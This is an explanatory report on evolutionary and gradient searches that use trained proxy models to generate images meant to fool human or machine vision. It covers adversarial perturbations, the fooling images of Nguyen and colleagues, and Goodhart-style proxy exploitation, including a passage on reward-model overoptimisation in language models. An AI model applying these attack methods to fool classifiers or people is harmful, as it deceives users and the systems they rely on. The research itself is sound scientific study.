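# Using evolutionary search with a learned fitness function to find inputs that fool human perception

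## What the search is made of

An evolutionary search for images that fool human perception is a computer procedure that randomly varies a set of pictures, scores each variation with a trained model, and builds the next set from the best scorers. Vision scientists use such searches to look for new illusions and to check how closely a model of vision resembles human vision. For example, in *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, Sinapayen and Watanabe (2026) tested a program, first presented in their 2021 preprint, that evolves still patterns of concentric rings. A neural network and a formula did all the scoring, and no person selected images while the program ran. When the two researchers showed a selection of the patterns to 293 people in March 2025, most participants reported some motion in the black-and-white patterns evolved for rotation, and the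 motion they described was mainly rotation.

### Generator, proxy and score

The generator is the program or network that turns a list of numbers, the parameters, into an image. For the ring patterns, it is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Changing one connection can therefore change the whole design. The target is the human response the search should produce, in this case seeing motion in a still picture.

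A trained model, the proxy, replaces the human observer. Sinapayen and Watanabe used PredNet, a network trained to predict the next frame of a video. They fed it the same picture twenty times in a row, so the correct prediction was the same picture again, and they treated any shift in the predicted image as the machine equivalent of illusory motion.

PredNet outputs an image, but a search needs one number per candidate. The fitness function converts the proxy's output into that number. For the ring patterns, it is a formula that rewards strong, well-aligned predicted motion. The two researchers arrived at the formula by trial and error, and they concede that this makes the result harder to interpret, because when people see no motion in a high-scoring picture, the fault may lie with the network or with the formula.

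Written out, the search looks for

z* = argmax f(g(z))

where z is the list of parameters, g is the generator, and f is the score that the proxy and the fitness function give the finished picture. The hope is that h(g(z*)), the human response to the same picture, is high as well. But h does not occur in the formula, and nothing in the procedure measures it.

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, use almost the same formula to find pictures that make a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex fire. They maximise the average of f because a neuron's response to the same picture varies between showings. They need no proxy, since the neuron's response is the score. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, compare this kind of direct search with a search on a substitute model. They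 cite the argument that a direct search avoids the problem of transfer, which is getting an image optimised on one system to have the intended effect on another (in this report, usually a person).

The main reason to accept the problem is that people rate pictures slowly. A typical run in Xiao and Kreiman's work scored 10,000 pictures. At five seconds per rating, one person would need about fourteen hours to rate them all.

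The generator limits the search to pictures it can draw. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator* (2016) treats this as an advantage, because a generator trained on photographs biases the results toward realistic images. When Xiao and Kreiman dropped the generator and let their algorithm vary raw pixels, it did poorly on most of the network layers they tried. Sinapayen and Watanabe restricted the search further by fixing the layout in advance, with neighbouring rings running in opposite directions. This helped the program find rotation illusions but prevented it from finding illusions of a quite different shape.

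### One generation, step by step

Xiao and Kreiman designed their method, XDream, for neurons but tested it on single units inside image-recognition networks. XDream starts with 20 random codes, each a list of 4,096 numbers, and then repeats one cycle.

1. The generator turns each code into a picture.
2. The unit responds to each picture, and the strength of its response is the score y.
3. Each code receives a weight, w = exp((y − y_min)/k), where y_min is the lowest score in the generation and k is the standard deviation of the scores divided by a "selectivity" setting, normally 2. A code's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total weight.
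4. To make each new code, the algorithm draws two parents and takes half of the numbers from one and half from the other. It then adds a small random amount to half of the numbers in the result. Twenty such children form the next generation.

With selectivity at 2, a picture that scores one standard deviation above another is about 7.4 times as likely to become a parent (e² ≈ 7.4). Weak candidates still have a small chance of being chosen, which preserves some variety. After 500 generations, one unit's response had reached 72.42. Its highest response to any of the more than 1.4 million photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, was 40.55. The algorithm used no information about how the unit computes its response.

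Other evolutionary algorithms differ mainly in how they produce the next batch. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) samples candidates from a normal distribution rather than producing them from individual parents. It then moves the mean toward the best candidates and adjusts the distribution's width and shape before sampling again. As *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out, CMA-ES needs only the ranking of the candidates, so two fitness functions that rank pictures the same way lead to the same search.

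Wang and Ponce tested CMA-ES against a genetic algorithm like the one in XDream, giving each 3,000 evaluations. CMA-ES scored about two-thirds higher than the genetic algorithm on network units, and a faster variant of CMA-ES scored 44% higher on monkey neurons. Covariance matrix adaptation, which gives CMA-ES its name, contributed almost nothing. The shape of the search distribution hardly changed during a run in 4,096 dimensions, and Wang and Ponce attribute the algorithm's performance to its gradually shrinking steps.

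### When a gradient is available

Evolution learns one number from each picture. If every operation between the parameters and the score is differentiable, meaning that small changes in the input produce changes in the output that calculus can predict, a computer can learn far more. It can calculate how the score would respond to a small change in each parameter, and then move all the parameters uphill together:

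z ← z + η ∇f(g(z))

Here ∇f(g(z)) is the list of those slopes and η sets the step size. This is gradient ascent. The calculation runs backward from the score through the proxy to the image, then through the generator to z.

Researchers usually use gradient ascent when the proxy is an ordinary neural network and they have its weights. It produces most adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that alter a model's classification. It can't be used when the score comes from a brain, because nobody knows the connections and their strengths, or from a commercial system that returns only a label. It also fails when the search changes something that can't vary continuously. NEAT, the algorithm Sinapayen and Watanabe use, changes the wiring of the CPPN as well as its weights, and a connection is either present or absent.

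Noise also affects which search method works best. Xiao and Kreiman compared their genetic algorithm with a method that estimates the slope by trying small changes in the code. The slope method did as well or slightly better on noiseless units, but when they added noise resembling a neuron's, it did worst in every layer and often found no good picture.

The old objection that evolution cannot handle very large numbers of parameters is weaker now that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, have used it to fine-tune every parameter of language models with billions of parameters. For image searches, the choice between the two methods is now largely practical, and it does little to determine whether the winning pictures will fool people.

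### What counts as fooling

The word "fool" covers several different effects. Sinapayen and Watanabe define an illusion strictly as a perception that misrepresents reality, that the observer can recognise as wrong by other means, and that persists anyway. For example, a viewer can put a finger on the page, confirm that the rings are still, and keep seeing them turn.

A change in the category people report is weaker evidence that an image has fooled their perception. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues added small adversarial perturbations to photographs and tested whether people's choices shifted toward the class the perturbation favoured. A participant who knows that the photograph shows a dog may still lean slightly toward the version perturbed toward "cat" when forced to choose.

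*Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) describes an experiment with 300 generated blends of a duck and a rabbit. Participants saw each image for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit." Because the images are ambiguous, neither answer is an error. The experiment is interesting for how the answers change as the mixture does.

All of these are effects on people. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) instead fooled image classifiers. They evolved pictures that the classifiers labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence but that people could not recognise. A person looking at one correctly sees coloured static. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, but gradient ascent also gave them mostly unrecognisable ones.

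This is proxy exploitation, in which a search raises the proxy's score by taking advantage of its errors, with no matching effect on people. Sinapayen and Watanabe also encountered it with earlier fitness functions. Their program produced patterns for which PredNet predicted motion, but neither they nor the people they polled informally saw any.

### Why a high score proves nothing about people

People trust a proxy because its output tends to correlate with human responses on ordinary pictures, but the search moves beyond ordinary pictures. The best image XDream found activated its target unit almost 80% more strongly than any photograph in the collection did, well outside the range where anyone had reason to trust the unit as a detector of anything. For a unit that responds to loudspeakers, the optimised picture had loudspeaker-like features but did not depict a realistic object.

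The algorithm also can't distinguish a candidate that scores 0.8 because people would see strong motion in it from one that scores 0.8 because the proxy badly overrates it. The finished picture's score doesn't help either, since Sinapayen and Watanabe's program runs until some picture reaches 0.8, whether or not people would see motion in that picture.

None of this means that the winners must fail. It means that somebody has to show them to people.

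### Testing on people

The obvious test is to show viewers a picture and ask what they see, as Sinapayen and Watanabe did, with a strength rating from 0 to 5. But people differ in how sure they need to be before they answer yes, so a cautious viewer and a suggestible one may have the same experience and give different answers. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* calls this criterion bias and notes that it is especially common when the judgement is hard.

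Many experiments therefore use forced choice. The participant must pick one of a fixed set of answers, such as "left image" or "right image", and may not reply "I don't know". Some people favour one position, but the experimenter can cancel this bias by putting the test image in each position equally often. Some experiments also add catch trials with obvious answers, because anyone who fails them is probably not paying attention. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) describes a task in which people judged whether two images were identical, with two plainly different pictures on every tenth trial.

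Forced choice is convenient because it has a known chance level, the average score from pure guessing. This is 50% with two options, 25% with four, and about 2.1% with 48. How far a score must exceed chance to be unlikely from guessing alone depends on the number of trials. With two options, a guesser gets seven or more right out of ten about 17% of the time, but gets seventy or more right out of a hundred only about once in 25,000 sets of a hundred trials.

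People can choose a network's label more often than chance and still choose a different label for most pictures. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed an experiment in which people chose among 48 labels for pictures like those of Nguyen and colleagues. On average, they chose the network's label for about 10% of the pictures, nearly five times the rate expected by chance.

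The choice of wrong answers matters just as much. Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of these pictures with four labels each. When the three alternatives to the network's label were random, people matched the network 49.8% of the time. When the researchers instead picked alternatives that shared some visible feature with the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%, against a chance level of 25%. For example, the alternatives for an orange curve that the network classified as a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Because the pictures were the same, much of the original agreement must have come from people eliminating the wrong labels.

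Comparing people's answers with chance also doesn't show which property of an image influenced them. An experiment needs control images for that, which resemble the test images as closely as possible but lack the property in question. Any perturbation makes a photograph a little worse, and people might misjudge it for that reason alone. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore flipped the same perturbation upside down and added it to the same photograph. The flipped version is as strong and has the same overall statistics, but it no longer lines up with the photograph, and most of its effect on networks disappears. If people choose the adversarial class more often with the unflipped version, damage to the image is a less likely explanation. In a later experiment they flipped the perturbation left to right, which is a stricter control because the two sides of a photograph tend to be more alike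 than its top and bottom.

Even a well-controlled forced choice leaves some doubt. A participant who must answer "dog" or "cat" cannot report seeing a fox, and may answer "cat" only because the picture now looks less like a dog. Veerabadran and colleagues addressed this by showing participants two versions of one photograph, each perturbed toward a different wrong class, and asking which looked more like one of those classes.

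It is harder to tell a changed perception from a changed decision. *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* describes experiments that biased people's choices in two ways. One was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. The other was to change the rewards for the answers, or how often each answer was correct. Both shifted participants' forced choices, but only the illusion had an effect when they instead had to reproduce what they had seen.

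## Pictures bred for people and then for a network, up to 2015

In the first programs that bred pictures, a person looked at every candidate, so the programs needed no proxy. In his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*, the zoologist Richard Dawkins described a program that drew branching figures, which he called biomorphs, from a set of numbers. The user picked which figures would reproduce, and the program drew altered copies of them. This method is called interactive evolution, and its fitness function is the person's choice.

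*Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) replaced the set of numbers with a formula that calculates each pixel's colour from its coordinates x and y. A mutation could change a number in the formula, swap one function for another or wrap the formula in a new function, so formulas could grow. The user saw 20 to 40 pictures at a time and chose one or two as parents. Interesting images often took at least 10 to 40 generations. Some formulas reached six lines, and Sims notes that users usually gave up trying to understand why a formula produced its picture.

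### The limits of human patience

*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) cites a survey of interactive evolution which found that a single user normally tires after 10 to 20 generations. Pooling many people's votes didn't solve the problem. The Living Image Project, a website that bred pictures by public vote, needed 300 votes for each new generation. In 14 months it collected 8,346 votes and completed 25 generations, and voters with different preferences cancelled each other out.

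Secretan and colleagues built the website Picbreeder to let users breed new pictures from one another's work. A user started from random pictures or from somebody else's published picture, chose favourites from 15 candidates at a time, and published the result when satisfied. Published pictures stayed on the site even after others had built on them. They took a median of 11 generations in the last user's session but had a median of 135 generations of ancestry. Of the 763 highest-rated pictures, only about 2% had needed 20 generations or fewer in total.

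By August 2010 Picbreeder held over 7,500 published pictures, the product of more than 155,000 selections. One user had published over 2,500 of them. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley put the total at almost 10,000 pictures after the site had run for seven years.

A picture's average rating was only weakly correlated (0.088) with the total number of generations in its ancestry. Most of the top-rated pictures had parents outside the top-rated group, so a program that kept only the highest-rated pictures would have discarded those parents. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley take results like Picbreeder's as a reason to ask whether setting an objective in advance, as every search with a fixed fitness function does, has a hidden drawback.

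### How a CPPN draws and NEAT changes it

Every Picbreeder picture comes from a CPPN, the same kind of coordinate-to-colour network that produced the ring patterns. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and applies one simple function to the total, such as a sine or a Gaussian (bell curve). Picbreeder's networks had three outputs, for hue, saturation and brightness, and took the pixel's distance from the centre as an extra input.

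A grey picture needs only one output. Let x and y each run from −1 to 1, and connect them to two nodes, a and b:

a = exp(−(2x)²)

b = sin(6y)

brightness = 0.6a + 0.4b

Here 1 is white, and 0 or anything below it is black. Three pixels on the same row work out as follows.

- At (0, 0.25), a is 1 and b is sin(1.5), or about 1. The brightness is 1.00, so the pixel is white.
- At (0.5, 0.25), a drops to e⁻¹, about 0.37, and b stays the same. The brightness is 0.62, a light grey.
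- At (−0.5, 0.25), squaring removes the minus sign, and the brightness is again 0.62.

The Gaussian makes the picture symmetrical. The sine repeats every time y changes by about 1.05, so the pattern also repeats from top to bottom. The picture is a bright vertical stripe crossed by horizontal bands.

If a mutation changes the weight on x from 2 to 4, the brightness at x = 0.5 falls from 0.62 to 0.41, and the stripe narrows along its full height. In this indirect encoding, changing one number alters thousands of pixels in a coordinated way. A direct encoding stores every pixel separately, so a mutation to one number changes one pixel.

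NEAT supplies the mutations, and it starts small.

1. The first networks connect the inputs straight to the outputs, with no nodes in between.
2. A user or a fitness function picks the parents.
3. The algorithm copies the parents with random changes. It may alter a weight, add a connection, or insert a new node into an existing connection. It also numbers each new connection, so that it can line up two parents with different wiring when it combines them.
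4. A new node often lowers a network's score until its weights have had time to adjust. When a formula does the scoring, NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species and makes them compete mainly within their own group.
5. The cycle repeats, and the networks that survive tend to grow.

The average published Picbreeder picture came from a network of about 50 nodes and 147 connections. But complexity alone doesn't produce a likeness. When Secretan and colleagues evolved networks with random selection, the pictures had plenty of structure but resembled nothing familiar. The site has faces, birds and fish because people chose them.

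### Training a network on a user's taste

Sims had already suggested that a program could spare the user the work of choosing by storing people's choices, learning what makes a picture succeed, and generating more pictures that meet the learned criteria. He called this "a difficult challenge". Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, attempted it by training neural networks of five designs on a user's preferences and letting them guide evolution in the user's place. This was an early learned fitness function, and it worked poorly. Machado, Romero and Manaris (2014), in *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, report that the best network had an error of 0.2 on pictures it had not trained on, compared with 0.24 for random ratings given in the same proportions as the user's.

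Machado and colleagues blame the training data. People rate inconsistently, partly because they tire and partly because they get bored with one kind of picture and start to reward novelty. A user also sees only a small sample of what the program can draw. Even a network that learned the user's ratings would probably breed more of what that user had already seen.

They trained a network, without using any ratings, to distinguish 3,322 paintings by artists including Cézanne, Klee and van Gogh from random pictures made by their own program. The network's inputs were 41 measurements of each image, such as its average colour and how well it compressed. Networks of this design misclassified less than 1% of images held out from training.

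Machado and colleagues then evolved pictures for the network to classify as paintings, and found one after about 250 candidates. By the tenth generation the best picture scored above 9 out of 10. The random pictures had mostly been either very simple or close to noise, while paintings fall in between, so medium complexity was enough for a high score. They had expected something like this, and write that evolutionary algorithms naturally tend to exploit flaws in a fitness function.

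This is a clear early case of proxy exploitation. The network's low error rate was accurate for the two kinds of picture it had trained on, but the search produced a third kind. Some later work on learning taste has had more modest aims. McCormack (2020) trained networks on one artist's preferences to filter and suggest pictures, and left the final judgement to the artist.

### Evolving pictures for an image classifier

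Nguyen and colleagues used a much stronger network, and their fitness function was its confidence that a picture belonged to a given class. Their main proxy was AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They also used LeNet, a smaller network that misclassifies fewer than 1% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset.

Running a separate search for each of 1,000 classes would have been slow, so they used the MAP-Elites algorithm. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes its general form. The user chooses some features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. The algorithm fills the grid with random designs and keeps only the best one in each cell. It then repeatedly mutates a randomly chosen design from the grid and works out which cell the offspring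 belongs in. The offspring takes that cell if it is empty or holds a lower-scoring design.

Nguyen and colleagues' version keeps the best picture found so far for each of 1,000 classes and compares every new picture with all of them. A mutated copy of the best picture for one class can therefore become the best for a quite different class. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching, and they cite an experiment in which it produced better results than separate searches did.

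With a direct encoding, evolution took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for every digit, pictures that the digit network classified as that digit with 99.99% confidence. With CPPNs, it took only a few generations. None of the pictures looked like digits, although CPPN pictures classified as a 1 tended to have vertical bars.

AlexNet was harder to fool. A direct encoding for it has 196,608 numbers, three for each pixel of a 256 × 256 image. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had a picture above 99%. Pictures encoded with CPPNs reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, so AlexNet was about as confident in them as in real photographs that it classifies correctly, for which its median is 86.7%.

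The CPPN pictures usually contain some features of their class. The "starfish" has a starfish's orange and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. These features often repeat across the picture, and when the researchers erased some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly. Photographs rarely contain many pairs of fox ears, so a network that had learned the overall shape of a fox should have become less confident as more ears appeared. Nguyen and colleagues infer that these networks rely more on local features than on global structure.

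The generator probably doesn't explain why the images evolved for the network mostly didn't look like their labels, because Picbreeder uses CPPNs too. When the researchers gave AlexNet some Picbreeder pictures, its top label was often related to the name the human breeder had chosen, so CPPNs can draw things that both people and the network recognise. The main difference between the searches was that a classifier's confidence replaced human choice, though they also differed in other details.

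Some evolved pictures, including a chain-link fence and a monarch butterfly, do look like their class to a viewer who knows the label. Psychologists began testing in 2018 whether people can guess the labels without being told. Nguyen and colleagues also entered a selection of the pictures in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted 35.5% of its submissions and gave awards to 21.3%. The pictures were accepted and won an award. The judges liked the patterns as art, which the search wasn't scoring, but that doesn't mean they recognized the objects named by the labels.

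### Why the best scorer disappoints

Simple statistics predict much of this. Suppose each candidate's score is

S = T + E

where T is the picture's true effect on people and E is the proxy's error. Let both be normally distributed around zero and independent of each other. We want the expected true effect of a picture with a known score s. For normal variables this is a straight line through zero, with a slope equal to the covariance of T and S divided by the variance of S. Because E is independent of T, the covariance is just the variance of T. So

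expected T given S = s  =  s × var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

Picking the winner by score does not change this, since the score is all that the selection used. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of the score is √(var(T) + var(E)). If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1, the winner of 1,000 candidates comes out like this:

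| Standard deviation of the error | Correlation between score and true effect | Winner's score | Winner's true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 32.6 | 0.3 |

The winning score rises as the proxy gets worse. When the error has a standard deviation of 3 rather than 1, the winner scores more than twice as high but has less than half the effect on people. The last column is 3.24 times the correlation.

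This model is too optimistic in one respect, because it implies that more searching always helps. With a million candidates instead of a thousand, the expected maximum rises to about 4.86 standard deviations, and in the third row of the table the winner's true effect rises from 1.0 to 1.5. The model predicts winners that fall short of their scores but still beat the average picture. Nguyen and colleagues' winners were mostly unrecognisable, so there must be another effect that the model leaves out.

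Very large errors may be more common than a normal distribution allows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed this case for language models trained on a learned reward, and the same algebra applies to pictures. They also treat the score as true value plus independent error, and they ask how the average true value of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. The answer depends on the tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. If the error has a light tail, as a normal distribution does, and the true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average falls back to that of unselected candidates. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes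 a target.

Suppose the error exceeds 10 in one picture out of a thousand, while the true effect is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true effect then exceeds 10 in fewer than one in 10²³ pictures. Almost any picture that scores above 10 is therefore an ordinary picture with a large error, and raising the threshold only selects for larger errors.

It's not clear how far this explains the fooling images. The theorems about selection assume that error and true value are independent, but Kwa and colleagues say this seems not to hold in practice. The two reward models they examined also appeared mostly light-tailed. A classifier's confidence cannot exceed 100%, so strictly speaking its error can't have a heavy tail. Once thousands of very different pictures reach 99.99%, the score hardly distinguishes between them, so the result depends on what most of them look like.

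### Leaving the training region

Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier of this kind learns where the boundaries between classes lie but not how far each class extends. The region on the "starfish" side of every boundary may be vastly larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. A picture deep inside that region gets high confidence even though it is far from any photograph. They suggest that a model which also estimated how probable a picture is could give such pictures lower confidence, but no model of that kind scaled to ImageNet at the time.

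The spread of the error in the formula varies from image to image. Training makes the error small near the training images, but it can be large elsewhere. Selection then favours images for which the proxy is least accurate.

Suppose that 500 candidates resemble the training images and another 500 are strange. The errors in the learned fitness function's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the familiar group and 3 for the strange group, while true effects have a standard deviation of 1 in both. The best of 500 draws lies about 3.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the best familiar candidate scores about 3.4 and the best strange one about 9.6. The search keeps the strange candidate, even though its expected true effect is only about 1.0, compared with about 2.7 for the familiar one.

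An evolutionary search makes this worse over time because each generation starts from the previous winners, so once a strange picture wins, its descendants are strange too. Testing the proxy on ordinary photographs measures the error of 0.5 but not the error of 3. Machado and colleagues' network could therefore classify over 99% of held-out images correctly and still fail within 250 candidates.

### Averaging and retraining

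If error is the problem, averaging several proxies should help, though it won't reduce any error they all share. With three proxies whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 3, averaging cuts the standard deviation to about 1.7, which raises the winner's true effect from 1.0 to 1.6.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether pictures evolved on one network would get the same label from another. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the top label for 64.4% of the pictures, and two digit networks that differed in the same way agreed on 46.0%. Networks with different designs agreed less often. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the pictures evolved for GoogLeNet, a more accurate classifier, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. With 1,000 classes, even 17% is far more than chance would produce.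 But when two copies of AlexNet agreed, the one used in the search was more confident about 97% of the time. The search had exploited some features that the networks have in common and some quirks of a single network.

Averaging gave only partial protection. When the researchers scored each picture by the mean confidence of three networks with different designs, evolution still found pictures that scored above 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes in 4,000 generations. The median score was 65.2%. Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that a person will agree, particularly if the networks were all trained on the same photographs.

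A more direct remedy is to retrain the network with the pictures the search finds added to its training set. Machado and colleagues had built their whole method on this cycle to force the program into a new style each round, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used it to try to stop the fooling. They gave the digit network an eleventh class for fooling images, evolved new pictures against the retrained network, added those to the class, and repeated the process until they had a fifteenth network. That last network's median confidence in the pictures evolved against it was still 99.15%.

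With AlexNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the new network also put 45 of 70 Picbreeder pictures, including recognisable ones, into the fooling class. It had learned to spot the style of CPPN pictures in general. The protection also depended on giving the fooling class about seven times as many images as a normal class.

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both searches on AlexNet and two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. With the original settings, the CPPN search reached a median of 90.8% on AlexNet, 51.6% on ResNet-50 and 79.5% on ViT-B/16. The AlexNet result was close to the 2015 figure. The direct encoding's weak result on AlexNet was mostly due to too little searching. With a larger population and 50,000 generations, its median rose to 99.9%.

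Gupta and colleagues then tried a much simpler method than evolving a population. Their program starts from a black image, sets one colour value of one random pixel to a random level, and keeps the change if the classifier's confidence in the target class rises. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median confidence was above 96% on all three networks, and less than 4% of each picture had changed.

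Retraining helped Gupta and colleagues less than it had helped Nguyen and colleagues. AlexNet's median under the CPPN search fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%. But ResNet-50's median under the direct-encoding search fell from 79.5% to 2.6% after retraining on directly encoded fooling images. The one-pixel search still reached 99.7% against a ResNet-50 retrained on pictures from that search, when Gupta and colleagues tripled the number of attempts.

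## Testing whether people see what networks see, 2018 to 2023

Around 2017, most researchers thought adversarial perturbations fooled machines but not people. In a well-known example, a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for an ordinary image file to store, while people still plainly saw a panda. In 2018, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, by Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, described human immunity to such perturbations as the current understanding and noted that nobody had tested it thoroughly.

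The belief that adversarial images could not fool people came partly from a common definition of them as images that machines and people classify differently. Elsayed and colleagues instead defined an adversarial image as one designed to cause a mistake, which allows for the possibility that it fools people too. They also had reasons to expect that it could. Perturbations made for one network often fool another with a different design or different training data, and a perturbation optimised against five networks is more likely to fool a sixth. This suggests that perturbations may contain real features of the wrong class, which people might also respond to.

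### Perturbed photographs shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues used ten image classifiers together as the proxy. They gave each network an extra first layer that blurs the image increasingly toward its edges, because the eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze. A perturbation that relies on fine detail elsewhere would have no effect on a person.

The photographs came from three pairs of classes: dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. To perturb a cat toward "dog", the program repeats one step:

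x ← clip(x + η · sign(∇ log P(dog | x)), x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε)

Here x₀ is the original photograph, x is the current version, and P is the probability of "dog" according to the ten networks combined. Because the update uses only the sign of the gradient, every colour value moves by the same amount, η. Clipping then keeps each value within ε of the original. Elsayed and colleagues set ε to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which makes the perturbation noticeable but leaves the animal recognisable to anyone with time to look.

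The researchers kept only photographs that fooled all ten networks. On two networks not used in the search, the attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time. When they turned the perturbations upside down, the success rate was below 1.5%.

Thirty-eight people then took part. On each trial, a photograph appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that interrupted further processing of the image. The participant pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". People made more mistakes with the perturbed photographs than with the upside-down controls. Veerabadran and colleagues, whose team included most of the same researchers, later reported a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference in error rates.

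In a further test, the researchers offered people only two answers, both wrong. For example, they perturbed a photograph of an aeroplane toward either "cat" or "dog" and asked people to choose between those two. If the perturbation had merely spoiled the image, people should have picked the target answer half the time. They picked it more often than that in all three groups, and the effect was largest for spiders and snakes. This is better evidence than the extra mistakes, because it shows that the perturbation influenced which wrong answer people gave.

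### Why the time limit matters

With enough time, people name a clear photograph of a dog correctly almost every time, so a perturbation that biases them slightly toward "cat" hardly changes their answers. As a simple model, suppose the evidence for "dog" over "cat" varies from one look to the next with a standard deviation of 1, the viewer answers "cat" whenever the evidence falls below zero, and the perturbation lowers the evidence by 0.2.

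- After a long look, the average evidence might be 3. The perturbation then raises the error rate from 0.13% to 0.26%, or about one extra mistake in a thousand trials.
- After a brief look, the average might be only 1. The same perturbation raises the error rate from 15.9% to 21.2%, or about five extra mistakes in a hundred.

Elsayed and colleagues also had a biological reason for the short display. Later visual areas of the brain send signals back to earlier ones, and a brief display leaves little time for this. The brain's processing is then thought to be closer to that of their networks, where signals travel only forward. The experiment can't separate the two reasons. With a longer look, either the brain corrects the error, or the pull toward the wrong answer remains but is outweighed by the evidence for "dog".

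Veerabadran and colleagues list other weaknesses in the experiment. The perturbations were larger than those usually used in research on networks. They may also have covered the parts of the picture that distinguish a dog from a cat, whereas an upside-down perturbation would often have covered something else.

An online experiment with cats and dogs suggests that this last concern has some basis. Participants had unlimited viewing time but still made mistakes on 13.5% of the perturbed photographs and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers concede that hidden details may account for part of the original effect, but these can't easily explain the aeroplane result, since covering part of an aeroplane doesn't make it look more like a dog than a cat.

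### Guessing the network's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can work out how a network had labelled an image that fooled it. They told participants that a machine had looked at some pictures and given surprising answers, and asked them to guess those answers. About 1,800 people took part online in eight experiments. Five used the evolved fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, and the others used images from three other research groups.

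The table shows average agreement with the network, which Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the published data, next to the share of participants Zhou and Firestone counted as agreeing more often than chance.

| Images and task | Average agreement | Chance | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN pictures: network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 98% |
| CPPN pictures: network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 91% |
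| CPPN pictures: guess the machine's answer from 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 88% |
| CPPN pictures: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% | 90% |
| Static-like pictures: match one of eight to a label | 29.0% | 12.5% | 81% |
| Altered handwritten digits: nine choices | 16.0% | 11.1% | 89% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise: two labels | 73.5% | 50% | 87% |
| Altered 3D objects: two labels | 59.6% | 50% | 83% |

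The last column gives a much stronger impression of agreement than the first column of figures. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, pure guessing produces one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues worked out how blindfolded participants would do under this rule. The probability of k matches is

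P(k) = C(48, k) (1/48)ᵏ (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

If participants guessed at random, 37.2% would match the network once and 26.4% would match it twice or more. Adding half of the first figure to the second gives 45% who would count as agreeing with the network. The observed figures of 88% and 90% are well above that, and the agreement is real. But none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half of the pictures.

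A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, applies a stricter rule, counting a participant as agreeing with the network only if the person's whole confidence interval lies above chance. The share who agreed with the network's first choice over its second falls from 91% to 31.3%. For the static-like pictures, the share falls from 81% to 8.4%, though partly because each person made only eight choices and had to match the network on at least five. Average agreement is a fairer measure than a count under either rule.

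The same post describes a problem with the digits. When Zhou and Firestone asked which digit the network mistook each one for, participants mostly answered 8, whatever the network's answer was. In the photographs with a patch of noise, the patch often contained a small likeness of the network's label. A person who picks "milk can" because the corner contains something like a tiny milk can has seen the picture correctly.

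### How labels and pictures change the result

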